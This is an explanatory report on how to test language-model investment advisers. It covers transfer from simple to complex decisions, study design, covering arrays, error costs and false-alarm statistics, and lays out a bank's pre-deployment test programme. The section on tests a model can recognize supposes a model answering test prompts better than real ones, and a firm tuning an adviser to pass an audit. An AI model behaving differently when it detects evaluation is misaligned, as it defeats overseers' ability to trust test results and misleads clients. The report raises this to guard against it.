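The main reason to expect failures on simple decisions to carry over to complex ones is that the same weights produce every answer. If training has left a model with a tendency to pick the first option listed, that tendency could affect its choice among several pension funds as well as its choice between two gambles.

The Rethink Priorities results fit this idea loosely. Claude Opus 5 varied most on the single gamble, and nine of the thirteen scenarios made it more cautious than bare gambles of the same size did. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash varied least, and only the investment scenario moved them. But this compares only three models, and some of Opus 5's extra caution in the scenarios may have been good judgement.

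Simple tests are also cheap enough to be useful even if their results only weakly predict failure on many variables. Repeating each of the eleven offers 50 times takes 550 requests, which would cost a little over a dollar at the average price Bakshi and colleagues paid. A firm could run the tests after every model update and investigate further whenever a result changed.

### Reasons to doubt it

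A simple test can't predict anything if every model passes it. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) gave models a psychological task in which a player bets on which of two types of box is more common and chooses how much to stake. All the models picked the more common type almost every time. But Claude usually staked more than 60% of its points, GPT less than 50%, and the most cautious model less than 30%. A tester who scored only the choice of type would have rated the models equally good and missed these differences in how much they risked.

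Reasoning could make a model's failures on easy questions overstate or understate its failures on hard ones. They would overstate them if the model answered easy questions carelessly but worked carefully through hard ones, as it may. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) supports this possibility, finding that models were more rational in realistic scenarios than in abstract ones. However, its benchmark includes personality questionnaires as well as decisions, so a high score partly reflects how a model describes itself.

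Scores on simple and complex problems may also rise together because more capable models do better on both, even when one score has no influence on the other. Zhou and colleagues also found that larger models scored as more rational overall. If capability explains both scores, a buyer who already knows which model is more capable would learn nothing extra from the simple test. Paleka and colleagues had the same problem with their forecasting checks.

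A model can also pass a test of one part of a decision and still do poorly on the whole decision. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of programming jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them. The models' choices to accept or decline were broadly rational given their own estimates of success, but every model was overconfident. A model that foresaw all its failures would have earned an average of 50 cents per offer, but GPT-4.1 earned about nothing, even after seeing its earlier failures.

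### Studies that compare simple and complex tasks

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, come closest to testing transfer directly. They tested two small models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, on three tasks, using the same 400 invented people in each. The models first classified each person as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. Next, acting as that person, they divided $10 between a stock fund and a government bond. Finally, they chose between gambles and a list of sure amounts.

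In the first two tasks, the answers depended on who the person was. Llama put an average of $6.51 into stocks for people aged 20 to 30 and $4.31 for those aged 50 to 60. In the third, the differences nearly vanished. A fitted parameter for attitude to gains, where values above 1 indicate a taste for risk, was 1.222 for the youngest group and 1.215 for the oldest. Llama had classified 94.5% of the women as risk-averse, but when it acted as those same women, the parameter was 1.219, which contradicts that classification.

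This is evidence that passing a simple test doesn't guarantee passing a harder one, but the simple tests were not very good. Liu and colleagues counted the gender difference as a success because studies find that women are more risk-averse on average, but classifying almost every woman as risk-averse looks more like a stereotype. The third task differed from the others in format and arithmetic as well as difficulty, and both models were small and are now old.

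*Artificial Finance* (2025) reports a similar drop in seven models, five of them from the GPT series. The models tended to judge lotteries by their average payoff, but they reasoned poorly about choices between money now and money later, which take slightly more thought.

Two larger benchmarks divide economic reasoning into small skills. Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024), in *STEER*, list 64 of them, assign questions to difficulty grades, and map which skills depend on which. For example, eliminating bad strategies in a game requires the ability to find a dominated option, which in turn requires transitive preferences. With this map, they can check whether a model that does well on an advanced skill is weak on its building blocks. For an advanced skill s, they add up

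|R(s) − R(x)|

over every building block x with a lower score than s, where R measures how much better than guessing the model does. Despite its name, "dependency robustness", a high total is a warning. Such a model may have learned the usual form of an advanced problem and could fail if someone describes it in different terms.

GPT-4 Turbo did best of the fourteen models tested. It was excellent up to grade 5, decent up to grade 7, and no better than guessing from grade 9. Scores on simple questions were therefore a poor predictor of where a model would start to fail. Asking models to explain their answers helped more on easier questions than on hard ones. All fourteen models predate those now trained specifically to reason.

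*STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 58 skills involving prices, production and markets. It tested 27 models on 21,000 questions, and most of the large ones did badly on at least a few skills. However, o1-preview, an early reasoning model, achieved top performance on every skill tested. For most models, then, a good score on one skill did not reliably predict a good score on another, while o1-preview's scores predicted each other well only because it was good at every skill.

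The errors in that study are relevant to advice. Models sometimes solved an easier problem than the one asked, for instance by ignoring a condition. They also worked backwards from the multiple-choice options, which they can't do when Dana asks for a number. In the most complex category, even GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly miscalculated deadweight loss, the value lost when a tax or price limit prevents worthwhile trades.

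A tester needs to know whether the models that fail when one fact changes are also the ones that fail when seven do. None of these studies measures this, because they compare easy questions with hard ones instead of increasing the number of facts that change within the same financial decision.

### A study that would settle the question

Such a study could start with one client and give each of her seven facts a second value, which makes 2⁷ = 128 profiles. Every prompt would list all seven facts to keep the length the same. The profiles fall into groups by how many facts differ from the starting client's.

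| Facts changed | Profiles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 21 |
| 4 | 35 |
| 7 | 1 |

The remaining profiles, including the starting client, would help researchers measure the interactions. Each client gives only one profile with all seven facts changed, so the study would need about 50 starting clients.

The study would also need a correct answer for each profile. Researchers could get one by giving every model the same written investment policy, including assumptions about markets and rules for how debt, pay and dependants affect the share of the portfolio held in stocks. The policy should include interactions between variables, such as a debt that matters only when the client needs her money soon. The study would then test whether a model can apply a policy to many facts at once, which is narrower than testing the model's own judgement but can be scored.

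Counting failures would be misleading, because changing several facts can hide an error. In the invented model, a client with debt and no horizon gets 20%, and one with no debt and ten years gets 40%. That comparison looks fine, although a longer horizon lowers the share for anyone with debt. Errors should therefore have a price. Under Merton's theory, if s is the recommended share and s* the correct one, the error costs the client

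½γσ²(s − s*)²W

a year, where γ is her risk aversion, σ the volatility of stocks and W her savings.

The one-variable tests can have a price too, even without a correct answer. If two answers should be equal but differ by g, or if they differ by g in the wrong order, the average cost per answer is at least

γσ²g²W/8,

whatever the correct shares are, as long as wealth and risk aversion stay the same. For a client with $50,000 and a risk aversion of 5, a gap of 10 percentage points costs at least $12.50 a year and a gap of 30 points at least $112.50. By this measure, the invented model's fault, which is 10 points in size, is a minor one. The tests should also involve close trade-offs, because models nearly always pass dominance tests.

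Researchers would then test whether the cost of a model's one-variable failures predicts the cost of its errors when two, four and seven facts are changed, using different clients for the two measurements. They should measure each kind of one-variable failure separately because, as with the forecasting checks, only some may be useful warnings. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which compares reasoning and conversational models, gives separate scores for sensitivity to the order of options, to the kind of explanation, and to the switch from gains to losses.

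To remove the effect of general capability, they would need a third score from unrelated tests, such as mathematics and reading. If r is the correlation between simple and complex failures, and a and b are the correlations of each with capability, the link that remains is

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

With r = 0.6, a = 0.8 and b = 0.75, the result is zero, so a correlation as high as 0.6 would add no information beyond a general ranking of models.

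A study of 30 models has about an 80% chance of detecting a remaining correlation of 0.5. With 12 models, the number that Buchanan and Foster tested, the correlation would have to be about 0.76 for the same chance of detection. Testing 30 models on 50 clients with 128 profiles each, ten times per profile, would take 1.92 million requests. This would cost about $4,000 at the average price in the audit by Bakshi and colleagues, or more if the models wrote out long reasoning.

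Researchers could use training to test whether the failures share a cause. They could reduce position bias in copies of one model, as Buchanan and Foster did, and check whether errors with seven facts also cost less. General capability should change little between the copies, so it couldn't easily explain an improvement. A result from Liu and colleagues hints that this might work. They trained their models to prefer simple statements that matched a person's risk label, and they report better results on complex decisions afterward.

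The study should report failures and passes separately, because a firm would use them differently. One figure is the share of models the one-variable tests had flagged, among those that made expensive errors with seven facts. The other is how many of the models that passed those tests still made expensive errors with seven facts. The tests could flag most of the models that make expensive errors, and passing them could still be a poor reason to trust a model.

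## Designing a test before deployment

Suppose a bank wants its app to use a language model to choose what share of their savings clients such as Dana should hold in stocks. The bank can't mark most of the model's answers right or wrong, but it can decide in advance what results would make it reject the model. It runs the least expensive tests first, and some tests depend on the results of earlier ones. For example, the bank needs to know how much the model's answers vary by chance before it can tell whether a shorter investment horizon changed Dana's advice.

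| Step | What the bank does | What a failure should trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision | Fixes the question, the range of clients and the cost of an error | If staff can't agree on a cost, narrow the product until they can |
| 2. Repeatability | Sends identical prompts many times | Use the median of several answers, or drop the model |
| 3. Binding rules | Checks totals, dominated options and reworded prompts | Stop testing until the fault is gone |
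| 4. Agreed shapes | Changes one fact whose effect experts have settled beforehand | Check the prompt for a missing assumption, then reject the model if the fault remains |
| 5. Combinations | Repeats the tests from many different starting clients | Send the affected kind of client to a human adviser |
| 6. Retest answers | Swaps each client's risk answer for one the same person gave at another time | Ask clients to clarify, or average their past answers |
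| 7. Known answers | Marks questions about interest, tax and fees | Hand those questions to a calculator or a database of rules |
| 8. Changes | Repeats steps 2 to 7 after every new model version or prompt | Go back to the previous version |

### The price of an error

The question has to be narrow. "What share of her savings should Dana hold in stocks?" has a numerical answer, while "What should I do with my money?" could produce any kind of answer. If the bank tests the model only on clients aged 25 to 75 with savings of $5,000 to $500,000, the app should turn everyone else away, because the bank won't know how the model treats them.

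The pass mark should depend on how much an error costs the client. For a client with $200,000, a 15-point swing in the share held in stocks moves $30,000 into or out of them. If stocks return 5 percentage points a year more than safe assets, as in the earlier examples, that changes her expected return by $1,500 a year. This figure is easy to explain to a board, but it overstates her loss if she holds too few stocks, because she also carries less risk. Suppose her risk aversion is 5, the volatility of stocks is 20%, and she holds 15 points less in stocks than is best for her. She gives up $1,500 of expected return but avoids risk worth $1,050 to her, so the error costs her $450 a year.

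The bank can run this calculation backwards. If it will accept an error that costs a client at most a fraction ℓ of her savings each year, Merton's theory allows the recommendation to miss her best share by up to

√(2ℓ/(γσ²)),

where γ is her risk aversion and σ the volatility of stocks. With ℓ = 0.1%, which is $50 a year for Dana, the limit is 10 percentage points at a risk aversion of 5 and about 7 points at a risk aversion of 10. A bank that fixes the cost in dollars gets a stricter limit for richer clients. At $50 a year and a risk aversion of 5, it is 10 points on savings of $50,000 but 5 points on $200,000.

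Nobody knows Dana's best share, but the bank can still use the limit to test the model. If two answers that ought to match differ by more than 20 points, they can't both be within 10 points of the best share, so the model fails. A smaller gap doesn't prove that both answers are within the limit. The bank could reasonably set a tighter mark, say 5 points, for differences that come from chance or wording, because those differences don't benefit the client.

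For clients near retirement, the bank could base the mark on the largest extra loss they can absorb in one bad year. A yearly average is the wrong measure for someone who may need the money soon. If stocks fall by 40%, holding an extra 15 percentage points in stocks costs the client with $200,000 another $12,000.

### Telling a fault from chance

Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's written advice had a standard deviation of 6.5 points across answers to an identical prompt. If a model's answers vary this much, two single answers can easily differ by up to 18 points. If the model tells Dana to hold 60% in stocks with 25 years to go and 70% with 3, the difference may be due to chance. With 15 answers to each question, as Ford and colleagues collected, the margin of error for the difference between the two averages is about 5 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a 10-point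 rise.

Ford and colleagues count a violation when the 95% confidence interval for a difference excludes zero. They warn that, with enough calls, this can happen for differences too small to matter, so they report the size of each difference separately. The bank needs to know both whether there is a violation and how large it is. Suppose its threshold for this test is 10 points. An interval from 1 to 3 points shows a real violation that no client would notice, and an interval from 12 to 20 is a clear failure. If the interval runs from 4 to 14, the bank should send more prompts before deciding.

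Averages are not useful for testing the binding rules, which apply to any adviser. If one answer in 15 allocates 110% of Dana's money, some client will receive an answer like that, so a single confirmed case is a failure. Software can catch a wrong total before Dana sees it. A recommendation of the more expensive of two identical funds is harder to catch, because the software would need data showing that the funds are identical.

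### Agreeing on the shapes in advance

The remaining shape tests depend on assumptions about the client or the market, so the bank needs experts to write the rules. They should write them before seeing the model's answers, because it is easy to think of a justification for a strange recommendation afterwards.

Suppose the bank separately asks three advisers how a third child should affect Dana's stock share. One thinks the share should fall because she needs a larger emergency fund. Another thinks it shouldn't change because the money is for retirement in 25 years. The third wants to know what childcare costs. None of them thinks the share should rise, so the bank can test the rule that it shouldn't rise and drop the stronger rule that it should fall. If a rule depends on an assumption, such as a secure income, the prompt has to state that assumption because the model may otherwise assume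 something else.

Each rule also needs an upper limit on how much the advice may change. Bakshi and colleagues point out that advisers are usually tested by varying an invented client and checking that the advice changes sensibly, which rewards the same sensitivity that amplifies a careless answer. If a rule required only that a client more willing to take risk be given no fewer stocks, a model would pass even if it moved Dana from 20% to 90% stocks for one step on the scale.

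The bank should judge the model's answers, not just its explanations. Ross and Lo had two other models compare the explanations that GPT-5.4 wrote with and without a web search for 100 clients. The judges nearly always preferred the search version for its use of current market conditions, and preferred it 83% of the time for depth. But searching also made the recommended portfolios more alike across clients. Someone grading only the explanations would have recorded an improvement even though the advice had become less personal.

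### Choosing the clients

Because the facts interact, a pass with Dana is weak evidence of how the model will perform for a client whose debts and horizon both differ from hers. The bank therefore has to choose which other clients to test. The table assumes seven facts with five values each.

| Design | Profiles | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One fact at a time, starting from Dana | 29 | Faults that need two facts to differ from hers |
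| Covering array, every pair of values | 29 | Faults that need three or more particular values |
| Covering array, every three values | 135–180 | Faults that need four or more |
| Covering array, every four values | 626–910 | Faults that need five or more |
| Latin hypercube sample | Any number, such as 1,000 | Any particular combination, by bad luck |
| Full grid | 78,125 | Values between the five chosen ones |

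A *covering array* is a list of profiles in which every combination of values of any two facts (or any three, or four) appears at least once. Seven facts make 21 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for a total of 525. Changing one fact at a time from Dana's profile covers only 189 of these, because at least one fact in each pair keeps her value.

A pairwise array needs at least 25 profiles, since any two facts have 25 combinations of values and each profile shows one of them. For up to six facts, 25 are enough. For seven, *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) gives an exact minimum of 29. The one-variable test also uses 29 profiles, so the bank can cover all 525 combinations without adding profiles. The table gives ranges where the exact minimum is unknown. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 135 profiles, and the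 smallest known array has 180.

#### How many facts a fault needs

Software engineers have studied how many conditions must coincide to trigger a fault. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is set to high and the time to 20 minutes, the fault needs two conditions. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) reviewed the evidence available at the time. Among 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to analyse, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the reported flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In an early web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of documented failures, and no failure needed more than six.

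Testing all pairs was less effective for planning software. In a program that planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, it found over 80% of the faults that kept the program from producing a correct plan, but only about half of the faults in the program's engine and interface.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this pattern the interaction rule. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, covering every combination of four to six factors gives very strong assurance, though no guarantee. For Dana's seven facts, an array that covers every combination of values for any four facts needs at most 910 profiles, about 1% of the full grid. Covering every combination for any six facts needs 15,625 profiles, a fifth of the grid.

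Testers have begun to use covering arrays on language models, according to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026). However, the interaction rule may not hold for these models. Programmers write explicit conditions, few of which mention five variables, whereas a language model combines everything in the prompt each time it answers. Small effects from seven facts could therefore add up to a bad recommendation, even if no two or three of those facts would cause it on their own. Kuhn and colleagues also limited their argument to programs whose variables take a few separate values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on a complex sequence of events, and a conversation is a sequence of events. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing image classifiers and similar systems, treats the rule as an assumption and notes that earlier uses in deep learning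 aimed at variety and coverage, without predicting how interactions affect a model. The bank still has a good reason to test pairs early, but it can't assume this will find 70% or 97% of the faults.

#### Comparing neighbours

One test can reveal a failure in ordinary software, but a tester can't judge a recommendation of 40% for one client without comparing it with the recommendation for a similar client. Two profiles in a covering array, however, usually differ in several facts at once.

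The bank can solve this by using each of the 29 profiles as a starting client and changing one fact at a time. That takes at most 29 × 29 = 841 profiles. This method also catches more faults than the array alone. Suppose a longer horizon wrongly lowers the stock share only for clients with a large loan and a low income. One of the 29 starting clients has both, so changing her horizon will expose the fault, even though it involves three facts.

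#### Ranges and wording

In a Latin hypercube sample, age, income and savings can take any value within their ranges, so it suits amounts of money better than five fixed values do. The bank can also fit a simple model to the answers to see which facts affect them. But the sample may not include every combination the bank wants to test. If the bank divides each fact's range into five equal slices, a sample of 1,000 clients will miss about a fifth of the combinations of four slices. An array of 29 clients covers every pair of slices, but a Latin hypercube sample of 30 will miss more than a fifth of them.

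Even the full grid tests only the values the bank chose. A test with incomes only up to £95,000 would not reveal that a model mishandles the British tax allowance above £100,000. The bank should pick values on both sides of any threshold where a rule changes the right answer.

The design can also include the prompt's wording. *M3-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, notes that an array's guarantee depends on how the tester divides the problem into factors. Suppose the bank has five layouts for the prompt and five orders for the facts, giving 25 wordings. If it treats the client as one factor and the wording as another, covering every pair means sending all 78,125 clients in all 25 wordings, or almost two million prompts. If it instead treats layout, order and each of the seven facts as separate factors, the minimum is between 29 and 35 prompts, according to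 Colbourn and colleagues' tables. The smaller design would include every layout with every size of loan, but it could miss a fault that appears only when a certain layout, a certain order and a large loan occur together.

*M3-Test* judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes, because earlier work found that tests covering more of a neural network's internal activity didn't reliably find more defects. The bank can similarly plant faults in a formula of its own, such as a horizon effect that reverses for clients with debt, and check whether its 841 profiles expose them.

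### False alarms

The 841 profiles contain 812 comparisons between neighbouring values of one fact. If the model's true answers never changed, testing each comparison at the usual 5% level would still produce about 41 violations by chance.

A standard remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Ford and colleagues used it when they checked, for each of nine question sets per model, whether any single set of dollar values could explain the answers. They counted a question set as a failure only if its p-value, the probability of a misfit at least that large by chance alone, was no more than 0.05/9, or 0.56%. After this correction, Qwen 3.6 still failed on four of the nine sets, and the other five models failed on all nine. The correction doesn't require the tests to be independent, which helps the bank because many of its comparisons share an answer.

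With 812 comparisons, however, the correction makes the test much less sensitive. If answers have a standard deviation of 6.5 points and the bank sends each prompt 15 times, an increase in the wrong direction would have to exceed about 9 points to count, against about 4 without the correction. The bank would lose less sensitivity if it treated the first round as a screen and retested only the suspicious comparisons. On average, a second test at 5% would flag about 2 of the 41 false alarms again, and a third would usually clear those. The bank must ignore the first round's answers when retesting, because it chose these comparisons for looking bad in that round.

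### What zero failures can show

A covering array is good for finding faults, but the bank can't use it to estimate how many clients will encounter one, because its profiles aren't a random sample. To estimate that, the bank needs a random sample of the people who will use the app and a definition of failure that it can apply to each of them, such as breaking a binding rule or moving the wrong way by more than 10 points when the horizon changes.

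If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures among n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the bank needs this chance to be at most 5%, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

To claim with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1%, a bank needs to test 299 cases without a failure. For a rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995. If one of the 299 cases fails, the bank can no longer make the 1% claim. To allow for one failure, it would have needed to plan for 473 cases from the start. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were 1% or more, the model would pass all 299 cases less than 5% of the time.

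Those 299 cases have to be different clients. If the bank sends 30 profiles ten times each and the model answers each profile nearly the same way every time, the 300 answers provide little more information than 30 would. Finding no failures in 30 cases supports only the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 10%.

The bank can also mislead itself by repeating the test until the model passes. Suppose the true error rate is 1%, and after each failed test the staff change the prompt in a way that makes no real difference, then test again on 299 new clients. Each attempt has about a 5% chance of passing, so after 14 attempts they are more likely than not to have a test with no errors to show the board. The staff should set the number of attempts in advance and record every one.

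The claim holds only for the population that the bank sampled. A sample of survey households with complete financial records doesn't represent people who type two sentences into a phone. Last year's clients may not represent next year's, particularly if the app attracts younger people. One group's failure rate can also be much higher than the overall rate. Suppose 4% of clients have an expensive loan and retire within five years, and the model fails one in five of them but no one else. The overall rate is then 0.8%, and the bank could truthfully claim a rate below 1%. If that group matters, the bank needs a separate sample of 299 of its members.

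### Changed minds, known answers and new versions

After testing how the model responds to facts, the bank should test how the model responds to clients who describe themselves inconsistently. Bakshi and colleagues recommend pairing each test profile with the answer the same person gave at another time, taken from a public survey or from the bank's own returning clients.

They suggest reporting the swing next to the *spread*, the standard deviation of the recommended share across clients. A model that recommends 60% to everyone has no swing, but it also has no spread. The ratio of swing to spread therefore shows how much instability the bank accepts for a given amount of personalization. For the seven models in their audit, the ratio was between 0.46 and 0.56 on the first 200 households. If their assumptions hold, discounting the risk answer for its unreliability would have lowered the ratio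 to between 0.24 and 0.28.

In that audit, a changed risk answer moved every model's advice by more than 20 points on average, and 20 points is the largest gap that a 10-point limit allows. Some people did change their minds, but none of the seven models looks ready to set Dana's portfolio from one risk answer. The bank could have the app ask her about any change, which worked well in a scripted test, or average her past answers. If the bank wants to give less weight to a single answer, Bakshi and colleagues advise doing so in its own software rather than by adding a warning to the prompt. The bank can then check the calculation and should be able to explain it to Dana.

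Some of Dana's questions have correct answers. If she repays her $12,000 loan at 7% in equal monthly payments over five years, she pays about $238 a month and $2,257 in total interest. On $50,000, a fund that charges 0.5% a year costs her $200 a year more than one that charges 0.1%. A person should check the model's answers to these questions against a key, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. The bank should send questions that combine several tax rules to tax software.

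The bank should test again after any later change to the model or the prompt. When Bakshi and colleagues tried a short warning about unreliable answers, the advice changed, so the bank should treat a new line in the prompt like a new model. A provider may also update a model without changing its name. To guard against this, the bank can request a dated version, where the provider offers one, and send the same 29 profiles every week. If the answers change by more than chance allows, it should run the whole test programme again. Each full run needs new client profiles, because staff who see the same 29 every week will end up adjusting the prompt to suit them.

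### Leaving the number to a calculator

The bank could also use a formula written by its staff, instead of the model, to make the decision. The model would talk to Dana, collect her seven facts, pass them to the formula, and explain the result. This amounts to a robo-adviser with a conversation in place of the questionnaire. The formula always returns the same share for the same facts. The staff can prove that the share never rises as retirement nears, or use a computer to check all 78,125 combinations in a moment.

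The guarantee applies only to the inputs the formula receives. Suppose a client has $50,000 in savings, safe future pay worth another $50,000, and a risk aversion of 5. The version of Merton's rule that includes future earnings puts 50% of her savings in stocks. But if she mentions in passing that half of her savings are in a former employer's pension plan, and the model records only the other $25,000, the formula correctly returns 75% for the inputs it was given. If she applies that percentage to all her savings, she holds $37,500 in stocks when the best amount is $25,000. Measured against her total wealth of $100,000, the error costs her about $156 a year.

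Small error rates also add up. If the model records each of seven facts correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all seven right for only 87% of clients. Many clients won't supply all the facts, so the bank also has to check that the model asks for the missing ones instead of making plausible guesses.

But these errors are much easier to test for than bad advice, because there is a correct answer to check against. A tester can write a conversation around known facts, some stated vaguely or corrected halfway through, and check what the model records. The app can also show Dana the seven values and ask her to confirm them before it calculates anything.

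Dana's attitude to risk is the exception, because the formula needs a number that she can't look up. The bank may want the model to infer that number from the conversation. Ford and colleagues describe several systems in which a model turns a person's words into numerical preferences for an algorithm to act on. In their own tests, these numbers depended on how the researchers asked for them, and they recommend checking the numbers against people's own judgements when possible. If the model estimates Dana's risk aversion, the formula's input will have the inconsistency that the bank wanted to remove.

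A formula also handles only the situations its designers anticipated. If Dana expects to support her father in a few years, a model might take that into account, but a formula with seven inputs can't. The earlier version of Merton's rule would consistently put all of Dana's savings in stocks if it counted her pay as safe. The model's explanation can also cause trouble, for instance by giving a wrong reason for the 60% or leading her to reject it.

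The two designs can work together. The model recommends a share, the formula calculates another, and a human adviser reviews the case if they differ by more than 10 points. This comparison catches large errors, and the adviser can decide whether Dana's father justifies the difference. The combination automates little if the shares differ that much for half of the bank's clients, because an adviser has to review each of those cases.

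### Tests that a model can recognize

These tests assume that the model responds to a test prompt as it would to a real one. The prompts in the audit by Bakshi and colleagues give a tidy list of facts and ask for a number in a fixed computer-readable format, but few clients write that way. A model might answer such prompts more carefully than a rambling message from a worried client, perhaps because its training included many similar exercises. It is mildly reassuring that the swings were much the same when Bakshi and colleagues wrote the prompts in the first person, as if from the client, but those prompts still asked for a number in the same format.

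Bakshi and colleagues warn that a firm could also cause the difference on purpose, by tuning an adviser to pass on their audit's survey households without improving its behaviour with real clients. They therefore released a method rather than a fixed test set, and they recommend that firms test on their own returning clients.

The bank can measure part of the problem. With its clients' permission, it could take real conversations, remove the names, and run them through the app's full prompt. It could then put the same facts into its test format and compare the answers. A difference larger than chance would explain would be a failure of invariance, whatever the cause. Changing one fact in each conversation would also show whether answers in ordinary chat respond to that fact as they do in the formal test.

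Before launch, the bank could run the model in the background for a few weeks, showing its recommendations only to staff. If the model passes every formal test but breaks the same rules in 3% of background cases, the formal tests are too easy or too easily recognized as tests, and the bank should rely on the 3% failure rate. Neither the formal tests nor the background run would catch a model that behaves differently only once clients can act on its advice, so the bank should keep testing live conversations after launch.

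### The same standard for human advisers

Bakshi and colleagues note that any adviser who ties the portfolio closely to one unreliable answer would show the same swing, and they don't claim that models advise worse than people. If the bank rejects a model whose advice swings by 14 points and sends Dana to a human adviser whose advice swings by 20, it hasn't protected her, because losing money to inconsistent advice harms her just as much when the advice comes from a person.

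The same tests are hard to run on people because advisers remember their clients, and 299 consultations with one adviser at $200 each would cost almost $60,000. The bank could instead give one version of a written case to 50 of its advisers and another version, with only the risk answer changed, to 50 others. If advisers' recommendations for the same case have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 3 points. That is precise enough to compare the average effect of the changed answer on advisers' recommendations with its effect on the model's, but it wouldn't show how consistent any single adviser is. The disagreement among advisers would also be worth reporting, since Dana's portfolio would depend on which adviser she saw.

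There are reasons to be stricter with the model than with a human adviser. If one adviser in a thousand has a strange view of debt, a thousandth of the bank's clients are at risk, but a fault in the model can affect every client with the same combination of facts on the same day. A human adviser may also notice that Dana sounds frightened and ask why, and a test that measures only the stock share doesn't capture that. On the other hand, the bank can correct the model for all its clients at once and check the correction overnight.

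These differences matter more for how much testing the bank should do than for how large an error it should allow. An error of a given size costs Dana the same whether the model or an adviser makes it, so the limit can be the same for both. But the model will advise far more people than any one employee, so the bank has a stronger case for requiring 2,995 clean cases from it instead of 299. If neither the model nor the advisers meet the standard, the bank can compare how much each costs clients and use the fixed formula where it does better than both.
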